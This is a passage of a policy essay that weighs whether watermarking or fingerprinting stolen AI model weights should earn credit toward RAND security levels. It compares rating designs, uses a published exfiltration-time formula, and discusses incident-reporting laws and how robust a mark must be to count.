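- **OpenAI** drew criticism in 2025 from Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, who had led RAND's study of weight security. Nevo wrote that OpenAI had committed itself to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

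If RAND or a successor counted marking toward SL3, a company that had promised SL3 could use marks to help meet its promise. The rules for crediting marks therefore matter more than the modest cost of marking might suggest.

### The case for credit

The simplest argument for fingerprinting is that it takes so few resources that even a small benefit could justify it. Brown and colleagues' mark takes a fraction of a second to compute. By comparison, RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger, and Nevo expects full-scale data centres at SL5 to need tens of billions of dollars.

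A planted mark has to be in place before the theft, which is another reason for a standard to require one. Without a requirement, some developers will think of marks too late.

Fingerprinting can help a developer repair the breach, and this benefit depends least on the thief's motives. RAND expects even an SL1 security team to try to find the flaw behind a breach and fix it. Suppose a developer keeps its weights on 40 servers and doesn't discover a theft for two years. If it had given each server's copy a new mark every month, a readable mark would show which of 960 combinations of server and month the stolen copy came from. The security team could then start with the right logs, if it had kept them for two years.

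Marks may also deter a firm that wants to sell a product or an employee who wants to stay anonymous. Both belong to OC3, the class of attackers that SL3 is meant to stop.

Finally, developers can't yet rely on preventing theft by the strongest attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practices fall short of SL5, and that on the present path AI will probably automate AI research before developers reach it. This strengthens the case for preparing for successful thefts, though fingerprinting is only one way to prepare.

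Brown and colleagues also recommend marking, but they compare it with other changes to the weights and do not propose it as a substitute for protecting the servers.

### The case against credit

The main objection is that a mark does nothing to stop a theft in progress. Brown and colleagues' own model of an attack makes the difference easy to see. They imagine a thief who has broken into a server and smuggles the weights out by hiding pieces of them in the model's answers to fake customers. The number of days this takes is

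*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a chance *p* of noticing on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

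For a text-only service running a model with 1.8 trillion weights, they assume that the thief compresses the model to 1/32 of its size, controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of each answer. They also assume that the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day. The table applies their formula to several changes the developer might make.

| Change | Days needed | Thief's chance of success |
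|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 83% |
| Closing nine in ten of the thief's accounts | 1,875 | 15% |
| Raising the daily chance of noticing to 1% | 188 | 15% |
| Marking the weights | 188 | 83% |

These figures depend on rough assumptions, but the last row would match the first under any others. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes security mitigations as measures that "help prevent unauthorized actors from exfiltrating model weights", a definition that excludes marking.

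No one has shown that the marks best suited to identifying stolen weights would survive a serious attempt to remove them. A standard that gave credit for them now would be relying on tests of whether they survive ordinary further training.

Credit could also do harm if developers used marks in place of more expensive controls. Nevo says companies spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and because heavy spending puts them at a disadvantage against competitors who don't match it. Such a company would welcome a cheap way to gain a security level. RAND warns that investment against one type of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Neither better encryption nor a mark will stop a bribed employee who is allowed to decrypt the file.

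Secrecy is also a problem because an outsider can't assess a mark that the developer refuses to describe. RAND has already dealt with a similar problem for other defences. At SL3, an elite outside team gets the system's design and code, employee credentials and anything else it needs for its tests. At SL4, the developer also treats details of its weight security as sensitive. An outside team could examine marks on the same terms.

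Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on risk reports, redactions and external review, which would give a developer a way to disclose marks to reviewers but not to the public. Where a company assesses itself, a secret mark should not count toward its security level. The commentary on Google DeepMind's framework criticizes it for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

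Marks can also complicate other controls. RAND's lifecycle guide tells developers to verify weights with hashes, but marking each copy differently gives each copy a different hash. A developer with 1,000 marked copies would need 1,000 reference hashes, stored where an intruder couldn't replace them. In an SL5 enclave, the marking program would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it could run.

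### Three ways to treat marks

Suppose a developer has implemented every measure in RAND's SL3 benchmark except one, so its researchers can still copy the weights freely between internal servers. It fingerprints every copy and keeps a careful register of them. Later it adds the missing measure, and some time after that it stops fingerprinting to save its engineers work.

The table shows how the developer would fare under three possible designs. The first, included for comparison, is a points system in which marks could offset a missing control.

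| Treatment of marks | Gap open, copies marked | Gap closed, copies marked | Gap closed, no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points that can offset a gap | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| No credit | SL2 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Required extra that can't offset a gap | SL2 | SL3 | SL2 |
| Separate rating for detection and response | SL2, can trace leaks | SL3, can trace leaks | SL3, can't trace leaks |

The points system fails because it gives the developer SL3 even though any of its researchers could steal a copy of the weights, which is the threat SL3 is supposed to address.

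Giving fingerprinting no credit toward a security level keeps the meaning of the level clear. But a developer could then stop fingerprinting its weights without lowering its level, even though a leak would be much harder to trace.

Requiring fingerprinting in addition to a level's other security measures would keep developers using it, and there is some precedent in RAND's inclusion of decoys and staff notices. But a developer that stopped fingerprinting would drop to SL2 even though its weights would be no easier to steal. A customer or regulator comparing it with another SL2 company could not tell from their levels which one had weaker defences.

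A separate rating avoids both problems, but somebody would have to create and run it. It should cover the whole response, because a mark is of little use to a company that keeps no register or deletes its logs. An examiner could take a marked copy of a test model out of the company, alter it and return it months later among several unrelated models. The developer would have to identify its own model, name the server and date, find the matching log entries and repair the weakness. The examiner could time each step.

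The exercise might show that the example developer recognised the copy in a day but needed six weeks to find the right logs. The developer would then know to spend money on record-keeping before buying a better mark. A company might advertise a good response rating to distract from a low security level, so the examiner should always publish the two together.

The separate rating gives outsiders the most accurate information of the three designs. If nobody is willing to run it, giving fingerprinting no credit is safer than adopting a rule that changes what SL3 means, and developers can still fingerprint their weights voluntarily.

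### Would the developer have to report a match?

A response rating could also cover what the developer tells the authorities. The law may not require it to tell them anything. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition covers the exfiltration of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A fingerprint match in a foreign company's chatbot would therefore not trigger the duty by itself, though a match in a model that criminals had used in a fatal attack on a hospital might, because it could connect the theft to the death.

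New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered weight thefts that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor and lawmakers then agreed to bring it closer to California's law. If the final definition also requires an injury, it would exclude most thefts discovered through a fingerprint match.

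RAND's advice at SL2 is broader, since it includes reporting severe breaches that developers only suspect. An unexpected match should qualify, because it would give the developer good reason to suspect a breach before learning how the copy got out. A response rating could require such reports for a good grade, whether or not anyone had been hurt.

### What evidence would justify credit at SL3

At SL3, marks might eventually count as one of the measures that discourage insiders, along with telling them that the company monitors their use of the weights. Three kinds of evidence would make that reasonable.

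The first concerns whether the mark survives attempts to remove it. An outside team with an OC3 budget of up to $1 million should try to remove the mark from copies of a model close to frontier size. The team should know the method but not the key, and it should use the compression and retraining that Brown and colleagues expect from a real thief. The mark would need to survive at least 14 attempts in a row for a developer to be 95% confident that its survival rate is above 80%, because a mark that survived only 80% of such attacks would still survive 14 in a row about 4% of the time. At the full budget, 14 attempts would cost $14 million.

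That is a demanding test, since a real OC3 group also has to pay for the theft from the same budget. Developers that used the same method could share the cost of the test, but they would have to commission several independent teams, because 14 attempts with the same tools might all miss the same weakness.

The outside team should also attack the marking process from within. With an employee's credentials, it could look for the key, alter the register or take a master copy before the software marks it.

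Evidence that marks change behaviour would be harder to get, because thefts of weights are too rare to measure a change. A developer could instead study lesser violations by telling staff at one office that every copy is traceable, saying nothing at another, and comparing how many unapproved copies its regular searches find at each. Fewer copies at the first office would suggest that the notice had some effect, but an engineer who stops making copies for convenience may be very different from one who sells secrets.

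### Why SL4 and SL5 are harder

The same test quickly becomes impractical against states.

| Attacker class | Budget for one attempt | Cost of 14 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OC3 | $1 million | $14 million |
| OC4 | $10 million | $140 million |
| OC5 | $1 billion | $14 billion |

No budget would let a commercial team imitate an OC5 attacker, whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA run quarterly exercises against important AI systems, using methods that private testers can't reproduce. Those agencies could also try to defeat a model's fingerprint. But they would probably keep a successful method secret, and the public would learn at most that the fingerprint had failed.

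Experts also disagree more about these levels. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. With so little agreement about established defences, it will be hard to show that a new one like fingerprinting should count toward a level.

RAND also requires independent layers of defence, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which must keep the weights safe even if all the others fail. A fingerprint can't be one of these layers, however durable it is, because it doesn't prevent theft. Durability also matters less against a state, which can avoid having its copy tested by keeping it on a closed network.

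Marks could still have a modest use inside an SL5 facility. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, a developer moving a full model between enclaves has to carry it on encrypted media. Such transfers should be rare, so the developer could give the copy in each one its own mark and keep a short register. If a copy later turned up outside the facility, the developer could use its mark to identify which transfer to investigate.
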